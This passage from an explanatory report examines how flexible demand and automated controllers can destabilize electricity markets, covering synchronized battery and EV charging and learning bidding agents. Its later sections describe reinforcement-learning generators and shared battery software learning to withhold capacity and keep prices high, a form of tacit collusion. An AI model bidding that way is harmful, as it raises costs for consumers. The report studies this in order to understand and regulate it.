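
The market gives battery owners little reason to stop. Elia settles accounts every 15 minutes, and within that time the surpluses and shortages largely cancel out. In the simulation, imbalances measured each minute grew while the 15-minute averages barely changed. Profit per megawatt fell as more batteries joined, but owners still made money above 450 megawatts. Of the three imbalance price formulas the researchers tried, one that averages the prices of different reserves gave the lowest costs from 300 megawatts upward, but costs followed the same general pattern under all three.

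The 450-megawatt figure is only a rough guide. The model leaves out reserves shared with neighboring countries and assumes that battery owners don't account for their own effect on the price, though a careful owner would. Its results are still stronger evidence than the 2011 simulations because the imbalances and reserve bids come from a real market.

*Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) reviews practice in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands for the Swedish research company Energiforsk. It concludes that timely data lets more companies help the grid, but that very frequent publication can contribute to overshoots. Companies also react to imbalance prices where the rules forbid it, so a ban would not remove the loop. Reactions to a national price can also cause unexpected peaks in the flow of power on crowded lines. *A congestion-dependent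 imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) proposes a price that takes account of this crowding.

### Forecasting the reaction

The loop in the 2011 paper depends on an operator that never learns how customers respond. A real operator could include the response in its forecast, and in the linear example even a poor estimate would be enough. Suppose demand falls by 60 megawatts per dollar but the operator believes the figure is 30. It looks for the price that matches the marginal cost of the demand it expects at that price. The feedback factor becomes

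0.02 × (30 − 60) / (1 + 0.02 × 30) = −0.375,

compared with −1.2 for the persistence forecast. Any estimate above 5 megawatts per dollar makes this market stable, and an overestimate only slows the return to equilibrium.

Roozbehani and colleagues were less optimistic, but they tested forecasts based only on past demand. In the linear example, averaging the last two intervals doubles the limit to 100 megawatts per dollar, because the highs and lows partly cancel. (Averaging did not help Snap's ad controller, which added each correction to the previous one instead of setting its multiplier from scratch.) In the paper's simulations with curved supply and demand, such forecasts could steady a market near its equilibrium up to a ratio of about 3, but above 1.05 they could not make it settle from every starting point.

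The way demand responds to price also changes over time. A car that charged during the last cheap hour may not need to charge in the next one, so the same price can have a different effect an hour later. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (2026) argues that the usual assumption of a constant response becomes less accurate as automation spreads, and recommends forecasting a range instead of a single figure.

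Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, consider customers' response too uncertain for prices to be calculated from a model alone. They propose adjusting the price to customers' actual response, and prove that their method is stable and close to optimal. The linear example shows why gradual adjustment can work. If the operator moves the price only halfway from its old level to the newly calculated one, the factor changes from −1.2 to −0.1. But the price also takes longer to reflect a real shortage. *Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements* (2026) proposes a price that follows the grid's frequency to avoid this delay, since a price fixed for 5 to 15 minutes misses much of what happens in between.

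In Germany, real-time tariffs usually follow the day-ahead auction, so devices receive each hour's price before the day begins, and retailers have to forecast demand. Hirth (2026) explains in *The overlooked price feedback* that a retailer that ignores its customers' batteries buys too little energy for the cheap hours and has to pay imbalance prices for the rest. If it expects the batteries to charge, it buys more for those hours, which raises their price and spreads the charging out.

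Hirth simulated 100 households on one local grid, half of them with batteries, in a country of similar grids. When prices did not reflect the charging, the local peak in demand was 83 percent higher than without batteries. When prices did reflect it, the peak was 6 percent lower. For electric cars, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reports that the peak rose 260 percent when prices did not reflect charging and 5 percent when they did, after allowing for the electricity that the cars add. Of the 38 earlier simulations of car charging in the paper's review, 34 left out the effect of charging on prices.

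These simulations calculate the equilibrium directly and assume that retailers forecast it correctly. They therefore show how calm the market would be at equilibrium, but not whether it would reach it, which is the question in the 2011 paper. Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet anticipate how their customers' cars will respond.

Hirth also describes a case in which a good forecast isn't enough. Suppose all batteries are identical and two night hours have the same price. The owners don't care which hour they use, so the price can't divide the charging between the two hours. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery switches to it. Once retailers anticipate the switch, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries all switch back. Differences between batteries can prevent this, as can contracts that let the retailer control the charging.

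### Devices that submit bids

If customers submit bids, the operator doesn't have to guess how they will react. In a double auction, buyers and sellers state how much they would trade at each price, and the operator picks the price at which the two amounts match. Suppose the customers in the unstable linear market bid for 5,500 megawatts minus 60 megawatts for each dollar of the price. The power stations' offers match these bids only at 50 dollars, where both sides trade 2,500 megawatts. The auction finds that price in a single step, whatever the last price was, so the feedback factor is zero even though the customers are as responsive as before.

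In 2006, the Olympic Peninsula project in Washington State tested whether flexible demand could postpone upgrading an increasingly congested transmission line to the peninsula. According to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016), many types of devices bid a price and a quantity for the electricity they would use or generate, including home water heaters and thermostats, air conditioning in commercial buildings, municipal water pumps and several generators.

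Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) report in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* that price signals sent every five minutes shifted demand and effectively managed congestion. The average household saved 10 percent over the year, according to Knowledge Problem's *Gridwise Olympic Peninsula Project Final Report*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which worked on both this project and a later one with the utility AEP Ohio, describes the latter's household auction with five-minute prices in *AEP gridSMART Demonstration Project*.

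These trials support the case for bidding, at least on a local scale. They did not test the one-way prices in the 2011 model, because the devices' bids showed how they would react before the auction set the price. The trials were also too small to show what would happen if millions of devices could move a regional wholesale price.

A bid for a single interval doesn't show how demand will change afterward. A water heater that waits out an expensive five minutes gets colder and then bids more, so the demand it avoided comes back later. A larger demonstration in the Pacific Northwest, which ran for two years, therefore had each location on the network predict its future costs and energy flows every five minutes. Greentech Media's *Results From the World’s Biggest Transactive Energy Test* quotes a project member who said that, judging by the available data, the signals had recommended the right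 kind of local changes.

In the United States, state regulators can stop independent aggregators, which combine the flexibility of many small customers, from offering the demand response of customers of larger utilities in wholesale markets. FERC had asked whether it should change this rule but withdrew the inquiry in April 2026 (*Participation of Aggregators of Retail Demand Response Customers in Markets*, 2026). Where a state uses this power, a customer's devices can still react to a live tariff, but an independent aggregator cannot tell the wholesale market in advance how they will respond.

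## Devices that act together because they see the same signal

Customers can strain a grid without influencing the price if they all receive it at the same moment and follow similar rules. Like the water heaters with identical timers, they do not have to react to one another.

### Why separate households average out

Electricity use in a single home jumps up and down as people switch appliances on and off. Across thousands of homes the jumps mostly cancel, because while one oven switches on, another somewhere else switches off. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated households whose demand varies at random around 0.5 kilowatts, or 12 kilowatt-hours a day. With the distribution they chose, one household typically deviates from its average by 42 percent. The deviations of N independent households add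 up only in proportion to √N, while total demand grows in proportion to N, so

typical deviation ÷ average total = 0.42 / √N.

Together, 10,000 households use an average of 5,000 kilowatts, give or take 21 (0.42 percent), and the total has practically no chance of reaching twice that average.

The √N rule depends on households deviating independently. If they all deviated in the same direction at the same time, the total would vary by 42 percent however many households there were. Real homes share a daily pattern that the model leaves out, but operators can forecast the evening peak. A price that changes hourly can shift demand in all the homes together at any time of day.

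### A battery with a price limit

In the model, each household has a battery and a controller that checks the market price every hour. The controller charges the battery if the price is below a limit that depends on how full the battery is:

price limit = k + (q − k) S,

where S is the charge, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), k is the limit for an empty battery and q is the limit for a full one. In one of the paper's examples, k is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour and q is 20. An empty battery therefore charges at any price below 40 cents, a half-full one only below 30, and a nearly full one only when the price is close to 20 or lower.

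When the price is below the limit, the household draws power from the grid for its own use and charges the battery at the full rate, which is 2 kilowatts for the 10 kilowatt-hour battery in this example. When the price is above the limit, the household runs on its battery and takes nothing from the grid until the battery is empty. The controller follows this fixed rule without forecasting or learning. The price varies at random around 39.46 cents with a standard deviation of 20.69, and in most of the paper's examples its swings fade over about five hours.

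Han and colleagues chose k and q to minimize a single household's cost. With a 40 kilowatt-hour battery, the household paid less than a quarter of what it would have paid without one. Even a limit that stayed the same at every level of charge cut the cost by more than half. But 40 kilowatt-hours is more than three days of this household's consumption. With a 10 kilowatt-hour battery, the household paid about three times as much as with the larger one, or roughly a quarter less than with no battery. These figures ignore the price of the battery and the energy lost in charging it.

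Han and colleagues then simulated 10,000 households with identical batteries and the same values of k and q, differing only in their consumption. A household that is charging draws 2.5 kilowatts on average, five times its normal use, so if all of them charge together, they draw 25 megawatts instead of 5. The researchers also tried charging at 6 kilowatts, which raises the maximum to 13 times normal use.

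Such peaks were common. Without batteries, total demand never exceeded twice the average in the simulations. With batteries, demand was near zero in many hours, near the maximum in many others, and in between less often. Households cannot buy more over time than they use, which limits how often peaks can occur. A peak of five times average demand can occur in at most one hour in five, and a peak of 13 times the average in at most one in 13. In the simulations, extreme peaks became possible once battery capacity passed a threshold, then became larger but rarer as capacity grew further.

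The peaks can come when electricity isn't at its cheapest. A full 10 kilowatt-hour battery runs an average household for 20 hours. If the price stays above 40 cents for that long, every battery runs down and its price limit for charging rises to 40 cents. If the price then falls to 39 cents, they all start charging at once, even though power may still be scarce and 39 cents is an ordinary price at which half-full batteries wouldn't charge.

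Slower price changes made the peaks less likely because the batteries ran out during the long expensive spells and households had to buy power at whatever the price was.

The price in this model is random and demand cannot affect it, so the batteries act together but don't create a feedback spiral. In a real market, heavy charging would raise the price, and some batteries would stop charging. If the batteries received the price late, they could overshoot, as the simulated Belgian batteries did, and the ratio of elasticities would help determine whether the swings grew.

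### Laundry that piles up

Like batteries, postponed chores can store up demand, as Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013) showed in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*. The consumers in their model have needs that can wait for a limited time, and the longer they wait, the more they are willing to pay.

An invented example shows how such consumers come to act at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 washing machines starts only when the price is no higher than its limit. After a wash, the limit resets to a random value between 0 and 20 cents, then rises by 1 cent for every hour that the laundry waits. If the price stays at 20 cents, the machines' limits reach it at different times, and about 100 machines start each hour. If the price then goes up to 30 cents for ten hours, no machine starts during that time, but all the limits keep rising. When the price returns to 20 cents, three quarters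 of the machines have limits of at least 20 cents, and about 750 start at once.

The price was 20 cents both times, but demand was seven and a half times as high the second time. No demand curve can describe these machines, because a curve gives one quantity for each price, but their demand depends on the price over the previous ten hours. An operator that estimated the machines' response from their average behavior would forecast 100 starts.

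In simulations by Krause and colleagues, demand sometimes rose to more than 100 times its average. The sizes of the bursts followed a truncated power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a burst rarer by the same factor, up to a cut-off. If that factor were four, a hundredfold burst would be 10,000 times rarer than an average one. If households acted independently, demand would follow a narrow bell curve and a hundredfold burst would never occur.

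How far a group of devices can exceed its average demand depends on how much power each device draws when running and how often it runs. For this reason, Han and colleagues' batteries reach at most five or 13 times the average. If all purchases are the same size, a hundredfold burst requires consumers that buy, on average, in fewer than one round in 100. That may be realistic for washing machines, but much of a household's electricity use cannot wait for days, so the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to the load on a whole grid.

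The model by Krause and colleagues is good evidence that waiting devices can turn small price movements into large bursts of demand. It cannot show whether those bursts would then destabilize the price, because its consumers faced a price series prepared in advance that their purchases could not change. Bornholdt told Phys.org, in *A seemingly obvious way to make the electricity market better* (2015), that competing consumers with smart meters can create an artificial market with bubbles and crashes. That comparison goes beyond the model, because in a financial bubble purchases raise the price and the rising price attracts more purchases.

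### Devices that also change the signal

Devices that respond to the same signal can enter a spiral when their actions change that signal. Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated smart fridges on a simple electric circuit in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017). Each fridge postponed its cooling cycle if the voltage fell below 98 percent of normal. After a sudden drop, all the fridges postponed cooling at the same time, and the voltage shot up. They then switched on together, which caused a much deeper drop than the first. The swings continued even after the cause of the first drop was gone.

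These fridges were all meant to steady the voltage. The ten batteries in the opening example responded in proportion to the shortfall, but a fridge with a threshold is either idle or running, so a tiny change across the threshold can switch the entire group. When the fridges reacted at random times instead, the voltage settled.

Flexible customers can also affect prices more slowly, through demand forecasts. In *Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017), utilities forecast the next day's demand from past consumption, with more weight on recent days, and a day-ahead market uses these forecasts to set hourly prices. Flexible customers then move their consumption to the cheap hours, which makes the forecasts wrong. The utilities pay balancing costs for the error, as do the German retailers that ignore their customers' batteries. The shifted demand also enters the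 next forecast and changes the next prices, so the customers shift again.

A few flexible customers lowered the total cost in this model, but a large number raised it. Each utility divided its balancing costs equally among its customers, so a customer who shifted a load kept all the savings from the cheap hour but paid only a tiny share of the cost of the forecasting error. The model represents each customer's consumption as a simple wave, and Kühnlenz and colleagues intend it to explain the mechanism rather than to predict prices.

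Having devices bid for power does not necessarily stop them from acting together either. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, found that heating and cooling devices coordinated by a market were prone to synchronization and power oscillations. Many devices, such as water heaters, may postpone their use during the same high price and then all bid more soon afterward.

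### Controllers that learn the same habit

Learning controllers can find the cheapest hours without a programmed price limit. In *Continuous Multiagent Control using Collective Behavior Entropy for Large-Scale Home Energy Management*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2020) simulated 200 American homes with electric cars, batteries and solar panels. Electricity was cheap from midnight to 8 a.m., and the cars had to be nearly full by 7 a.m. The researchers rewarded the controllers for lowering the household's electricity cost. All the homes trained one policy, so they shared a model as well as a price.

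| Controller | Operating cost | Average daily peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: charge on arrival | $263,195 | 1,360 kW |
| Learner designed for a single home | $113,674 | 1,249 kW |
| Learners that estimate what the group will do from the previous day | $74,437 | 1,422 kW |
| Learners with a trained forecast of the group | $67,372 | 1,433 kW |
| Same, with a penalty for charging hard together | $74,559 | 876 kW |

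The learners with the trained forecast cut costs by three quarters compared with the fixed rule, but their peak was 5 percent higher. The peak came between midnight and 1 a.m., when most of the cars charged at high rates, and by 5 a.m. the cars were using little of the cheap power still available.

Giving the controllers a forecast of what the others would do did not help, because they used it to save money and had no incentive to avoid drawing power at the same time. The single-home learner had a lower peak than the fixed rule, so these results do not show that controllers trained without regard to their neighbors generally create higher peaks. Another such learner, with finer control over charging, peaked at 1,375 kilowatts, barely above the fixed rule.

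Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues penalized a controller for charging close to the maximum rate when the rest of the group was too. The penalty was small if everyone charged at a moderate rate or only a few charged fast. The peak fell by 39 percent, from 7.2 kilowatts per home to 4.4, while costs rose by about 11 percent.

An earlier method that rewarded each controller for being unpredictable worked less well. In a different set of learners, it lowered the peak by only 12 percent, from 1,360 to 1,195 kilowatts. Some controllers earned the reward by discharging their cars during the cheap hours, then had to recharge them between 4 and 6 a.m., which produced a second peak.

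The penalty works only if households accept it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a household might lower its own bill by leaving the scheme and charging at full speed, which would raise the community's peak demand.

More recently, *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) distinguished training controllers together from coordinating them while they run. The study simulated 25 homes with heat pumps, batteries and solar panels in a cold climate. The homes had to keep their combined consumption at a constant target. The learning controllers were trained on January data and tested on February data without further learning.

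| Method | Average excess over target | Typical hourly deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% |
| Learners trained separately | 24.8% | 61.5% |
| Learners trained jointly | 37.8% | 71.7% |
| Central planner | 8.8% | 56.7% |
| Central planner for batteries, learners for heating | 4.8% | 57.1% |

The jointly and separately trained learners received the same reward, based on the whole district's consumption and comfort. In joint training, a shared evaluator also received the state of the entire district, but after training, homes in both groups acted on their own readings. Those readings did not include the district's total consumption during the test, so a home could not detect whether its neighbors had already responded. The central planner had access to the total and could adjust for it.

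The differences are smaller in the last column, which is closer to a measure of peaks. The combined method came within 5 percent of the target on average, but in a typical hour it was off by more than half. The central planner also had perfect forecasts, which no real planner would have, and it let indoor temperatures leave the comfort range in about 25 percent of hours, compared with 17 percent for the combined method.

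Joint training sometimes flattens demand. *Demand-Side Scheduling Based on Multi-Agent Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Smart Grids* (2020) reports that jointly trained controllers in a simulation of 32 households spread the morning peak across the afternoon, with a weaker effect on the evening peak. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a field trial in which a learning controller reduced peaks in 13 buildings on a district heating network. The evidence that learning controllers create new peaks comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on what the designers reward and what the controllers can observe.

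### Electric cars at the off-peak hour

Measurements of synchronized demand come mostly from electric cars on time-of-use rates. Owners can set the car or its app to start charging when the cheap period begins. Cars on the same schedule then start charging together, without any learning or live price.

This pattern was already visible in electric-car charging in 2013. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Residential Charging Behavior*, drivers in San Diego usually plugged in when they got home, but charging typically began only after midnight, when the cheapest rate started. In Nashville, where drivers in the same project had no time-of-use rates, charging built up from late afternoon and peaked at around 8 p.m.

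A field experiment in Alberta shows how large such a peak can be on a neighborhood's equipment. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 202 electric cars into three groups. Owners in the first group received 3.5 Canadian cents, a discount of about 19 percent, for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Owners in the second group received the same amount at any hour but let an app schedule the charging. The control group stayed on a flat rate.

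The equipment at risk was the transformer, which is the last device between the network and the customer and often serves fewer than a dozen homes. Few neighborhoods in the area had enough electric cars to test a real one, so Bailey and colleagues assigned the cars to imaginary transformers in groups of ten. They gave each transformer a random capacity, added typical household consumption to the measured charging, and recorded how far the total exceeded that capacity.

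The discount helped the wider grid as intended. Home charging in the off-peak hours rose by 54 percent, and overloads in the peak hours fell by 70 percent. But overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133 percent. Because the two periods have the same number of hours, the increase outweighed the decrease, and total overload across the day grew by about a tenth. The average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer was 24 percent higher than in the control group.

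With scheduled charging, the maximum was 17 percent lower than in the control group, and peak-hour overloads fell nearly as much as with the discount. Before the experiment, a typical car took about 22 kilowatt-hours on a day when it charged, at up to 7 kilowatts. Ten such cars would draw 70 kilowatts if they all started at 10 p.m., but only about 28 if scheduling spread their charging evenly over the eight hours until 6 a.m.

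Owners rarely overrode the schedule, doing so in 44 of 5,743 cases. But 20 of the 70 cars in the scheduled group left the experiment, compared with nine of the 70 in the discount group. Password problems between the app and Tesla's systems accounted for nine of those 20 departures. When Bailey and colleagues replaced the missing cars with randomly chosen ones from the control group, the benefit of scheduling shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

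The measured increase of 24 percent is far below the fivefold peaks in the battery simulations. Real cars arrive with different amounts of charge, not all plug in every night, and some owners ignore a discount of a few cents. The imaginary transformers may also understate the problem, because real neighbors often have similar commutes and habits. Bailey and colleagues expect hourly prices to make the crowding worse than time-of-use rates do, since the cheapest period could shrink from eight hours to one or two, but their experiment did not test this.

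## Learning agents that bid in electricity markets

Power stations and large batteries help set the price that household devices react to, and many of these sellers now use software to choose their offers. If the software learns from its profits, each program's offers also affect what the other programs learn.

### What a seller submits

In Australia's wholesale market, a power station offers its output as ten pairs of price and quantity, for example 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, another 30 at $90 and so on. The seller fixes the ten prices the day before, but it can rebid, which means moving quantities between those prices, almost until the operator runs each five-minute auction. The last offer the operator needs, called the marginal offer, sets a single price for every seller in the region.

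In staff research from 2024, the AEMC, the commission that makes the rules for this market, explained why paying every seller the same price should encourage them to offer at cost. A seller that offers at cost still receives the market price when that price is higher, while a seller that asks for more may miss a sale that would have covered its costs. This reasoning fails when a seller is large enough to move the price or when several sellers raise their offers together.

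A battery submits offers to charge as well as to discharge. The main cost of discharging is the later sale it gives up, since energy sold at 6 p.m. for $150 cannot be sold at 7 p.m. for $400. A high offer to discharge may therefore reflect either a sensible forecast or an attempt to push up the price, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

### Two sellers and a learned habit

Suppose generators A and B can each produce 100 megawatts at a cost of $20 per megawatt-hour. Demand is 300 megawatts. Other power stations supply the rest, and their offers rise by 25 cents for each extra megawatt. A and B can each offer all 100 megawatts or withhold 30.

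| Offers | Price | A's hourly profit | B's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer 100 MW | $40.00 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| A offers 100 MW, B offers 70 MW | $47.50 | $2,750 | $1,925 |
| Both offer 70 MW | $55.00 | $2,450 | $2,450 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by offering everything, and the same is true of B. But both earn more if both withhold.

Suppose each generator uses Q-learning, as the simulated ad bidders did, but gives no weight to future profit. After each round, the program updates its estimate for the choice it made, moving it halfway toward the profit it earned. All estimates start at $3,000, and a program offers everything if its estimates are tied.

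| Round | A offers | B offers | A's estimates (100 MW / 70 MW) | B's estimates (100 MW / 70 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 / 3,000 | 2,500 / 3,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 2,500 / 2,725 | 2,500 / 2,725 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 2,500 / 2,588 | 2,500 / 2,588 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 2,500 / 2,519 | 2,500 / 2,519 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 2,500 / 2,484 | 2,500 / 2,484 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 2,250 / 2,484 | 2,250 / 2,484 |
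| 7 | 70 | 70 | 2,250 / 2,467 | 2,250 / 2,467 |
| 8 | 100 (random trial) | 70 | 2,500 / 2,467 | 2,250 / 2,196 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 2,250 / 2,467 | 2,125 / 2,196 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 2,250 / 2,459 | 2,125 / 2,323 |

By round 7, both programs have learned to withhold. They started with the same estimates and have always acted alike, so each has compared only the $2,000 it earns when both offer everything with the $2,450 it earns when both withhold. Each program's estimates link profit only to its own choice, although the profit also depended on the other's choice. In round 8, A tries offering everything and earns $300 more. B's profit drops, so B also offers everything in round 9, and A earns $450 less than it did by withholding. Both then return to withholding. Neither program can represent its rival, although the sequence looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

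The habit can break if A tries again after the estimates for withholding have settled near $2,450. The two programs' choices then stop matching, and after about a dozen rounds both programs offer everything. They keep doing so until they happen to withhold in the same round.

Programs that remember the last price and count future profit can keep the price high more reliably. Suppose both programs withhold after a price of $55 or $40 and offer everything after $47.50. A program that offers everything when it should withhold gains $300 in that round and loses $450 in the next, so withholding is more profitable if its discount factor is above two thirds.

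Withholding is harder to sustain with more sellers. If three companies share the same 200 megawatts and each withholds 30 percent, a company that breaks the pattern gains $367 and then loses $300 in the next round. One round of punishment is therefore too little to deter it, whatever the discount factor.

An algorithm that calculates what both choices would have earned can eliminate the habit, because offering everything would have earned more in every round, by either $75 or $300. The same kind of information raised the low bids that Q-learners had settled on in simulated ad auctions.

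Contracts can also remove the incentive to withhold. Many generators sell part of their output in advance at a fixed price, so they gain nothing on that part when the market price rises. In the example, withholding by both sellers is no longer profitable once each has sold more than 30 megawatts in advance. If each has sold 80 megawatts, withholding costs each seller $750 an hour. AEMC expects contracts to dampen collusion for this reason, but less in the long run, because new contracts will reflect the higher prices.

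### Four learning generators on a small grid

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) describes a richer simulation, in which four generators compete on a test grid with seven locations. Its 18 markets cover every combination of three levels of demand and three degrees of difference in the generators' costs, with and without limits on the power lines.

Each program chose how steeply its offers rose above its true cost. It learned by a policy-gradient method, in which one neural network chooses the offer, others estimate the resulting profit, and the first shifts toward offers with higher estimated profit. Each program observed its own sales, its own profit, and the price at every location, but not its rivals' offers. Each market ran for 100,000 auctions, and the researchers measured the last 10,000, when the programs had stopped experimenting.

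The generators could produce 157 megawatts in total, and demand was between 66 and 96, so without line limits the others could have met demand if any one of them had withdrawn. In that case, prices were generally only modestly higher than they would have been if every generator had offered its power at cost. With line limits, prices were much higher, and they were highest when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. When a line is full, it can't carry any more cheap power to the customers behind it, so the local generator has less competition.

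High prices alone do not prove that the programs had learned to cooperate, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested for cooperation in three of the markets with line limits. They forced one generator to maximize its immediate profit and watched the others. In the two markets with low demand, rivals cut their offers, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, with medium demand, rivals did not respond this way, and the deviating generator kept its gain. The researchers attribute the high price there to ordinary market power.

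When the programs were retrained with very little memory and very little weight on future profit, the punishment disappeared from both low-demand markets, but offers did not consistently fall. Much of the price increase therefore came from the line limits and would have occurred without learned cooperation.

The researchers chose these three markets partly because they looked suspicious, so finding such behavior in two of them does not show how common it is. Demand was also constant within each market. During training, the networks that estimated profit could use market-wide information that competing companies would not normally share.

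### Cycles, payment rules and large sellers

Learned prices do not always settle. In one of the two low-demand markets, the programs' behavior kept changing in a regular pattern, and the versions with little memory converged more smoothly. In earlier work that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou cite, Q-learners that took turns setting prices ended up either at a steady high price or in a cycle above the competitive level.

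The payment rule can determine which of the two occurs. Suppose two sellers with 100 megawatts each and costs of $20 face a demand of 150 megawatts, with no other suppliers and a price cap of $100. If each is paid the price it asks for, the seller with the lower price sells 100 megawatts and the other only 50, so they undercut each other in small steps. At about $60, undercutting earns no more than selling the remaining 50 megawatts at $100. One seller then raises its price back to $100, and the undercutting starts again. This cycle is the reverse of the one among Overture's bidding robots, whose bids climbed and then suddenly dropped.

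With a single price for everyone, the cycle can stop. If one seller asks $20 and the other $100, both receive $100 and neither gains by changing its offer. The price is steadier, but also higher than at any other point in the cycle. The 2022 review *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* describes a study in which learning sellers also produced higher prices under a single price in every setting.

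Both sellers in this example have market power because neither can meet demand alone. In *Evaluating Uncertainties in Electricity Markets via Machine Learning and Quantum Computing* (2024), six learning generators bid close to the price cap at peak demand, when the grid needed all of them. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) varied how much of a simulated country's generating capacity a learning program controlled. Prices rose steeply once its share passed about 35 percent, but a cap at roughly twice the average price greatly reduced the effect. Neither result requires programs to react to one another, because a large seller can learn by itself that withholding is profitable.

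### Batteries that rebid every few minutes

Sellers in Australia's main electricity market submitted 5.4 million rebids in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's annual review, *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). Batteries accounted for 49 million of the 2025 total. Across the energy and reserve markets, the average unit submitted a bid about every three minutes.

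Most of this activity comes from auto-bidding, which the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines as an algorithm that follows pre-defined instructions with little or no human intervention. Such software may learn less than the simulated generators. According to the AEMC, one of the main products, Mosaic, uses machine learning to forecast prices and then calculates the best bids for that forecast. Its forecasts can improve with data while its bidding rule stays the same, so simulations of programs that learn by trial and error are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

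The spread of batteries has mostly increased competition. Batteries add supply in the evening, and their operators compete with one another for cheap power. In early 2024, operators offered 90 percent of their charging capacity at prices below zero, meaning they would take electricity only if paid to do so. Two years later, the share was 68 percent.

AER compared seven batteries in New South Wales during the tightest market conditions of 2025. The two whose owners had no other type of power plant in the market offered 60 percent of their capacity below the market price, while the five that belonged to larger portfolios offered 35 percent. A company with other power stations earns more on all their output when the price is high, so it has more reason to withhold a battery's capacity, whether or not it uses a learning algorithm.

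### Competitors with the same software

The strongest evidence that bidding software affects competition in this market comes from batteries that have different owners but the same software provider. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, matched large Australian batteries to their providers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Mosaic, ran two thirds of the battery capacity whose provider he could identify.

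Batteries with the same provider tended to bid at similar levels and rebid at similar times. This synchronization grew after July 2025, when the market began to publish how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. That information also helped batteries discharge when power was scarce. Identical programs with identical data would make similar choices even if each served only its own client, so similar bids do not prove cooperation.

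To separate the two, Eschenbaum estimated the value of each battery's stored energy and recalculated past auctions as if the battery had offered more power at the market price. He then asked which value of λ best explained the choices that the batteries had made, if each maximized

own profit + λ × profit of other owners' batteries with the same software.

Suppose an extra sale would earn the owner $300 but cost those other batteries $500 by lowering the price. The battery should make the sale if λ = 0 and hold back if λ = 1. During the evening peak, the estimate of λ was close to 1 only when the provider ran more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity with offers near the market price. Below that share, the batteries appeared to serve only their owners. Above about 70 percent, one owner usually dominated, which left too few cases to test.

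Eschenbaum repeated the analysis with 500 sets of comparable batteries from other providers, and none explained the behavior as well. The cost to consumers was modest, about $5.5 million a year. That estimate assumes rivals would not have changed their bids in response.

This evidence is much closer to real markets than the Q-learning simulations, but it points to a different mechanism. The batteries may act together because one provider's software plans for all of them or applies the same rule to each, and it is impossible to tell which from the bids. Either could happen without separate programs learning from each other to withhold capacity.

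### What regulators say about price spikes

The AER found no sustained market power across the Australian market in its 2026 review, although it said that underlying conditions did not fully explain some companies' bidding. It lists collusion between bidding programs as a risk, including when competitors use the same provider, but attributes the price spikes it explains to other causes. Between May and August 2024, for example, coal power stations raised prices by rebidding for commercial reasons, and prices in New South Wales stayed so high that a temporary cap took effect for a week.

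In another quarter, half-hourly prices passed $5,000 on 54 occasions. The regulator then warned that rebidding by generators and batteries might be inefficient even if it did not technically break the rules, according to RenewEconomy's *Bad for consumers*. This criticism of how companies bid could apply even if their programs had not reacted to one another.

Auto-bidders can also have trouble with price spikes they did not cause. On the evening of July 30, 2024, South Australia's electricity price exceeded $1,000 in 32 five-minute intervals. WattClarity's *With the benefit of hindsight* (2024) examines the region's limited connections to other regions, the behavior of its batteries and the difficulties such extreme conditions create for the batteries' bidding software.

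In Europe's intraday markets, traders post orders to buy and sell power for later the same day. Much of the trading is continuous, so each match has its own price. Automated systems executed 44 percent of the volume on the EPEX exchange in 2020 and 70 percent in 2024, according to the *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) from ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. The number of orders per completed trade has also grown since 2016, which is consistent with programs constantly revising their orders. But only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants had told regulators that they trade by algorithm, so official records don't reliably show who does.

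ACER says that fast trading can make prices harder to read and crowd the market with orders, but its main example of harm is a scheme that people planned and programs carried out. In 2024, Spain's regulator sanctioned three companies whose programs had allegedly flooded an exchange with invalid orders. The aim was to slow the exchange's computers so that the companies' real offers would be first in the queue when extra capacity on the connection with France became available.

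These measurements cannot rule out spirals between programs, because a count of rebids or orders measures how active the software is, not whether one program's change caused the next. To find out, regulators would need to identify the algorithms and test how each responds when another changes its bids, as the researchers did in the simulation with four generators. From October 2027, companies will have to report which algorithm placed each trade in the EU, which will help regulators identify the algorithms.

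### A thought experiment that ends in a blackout

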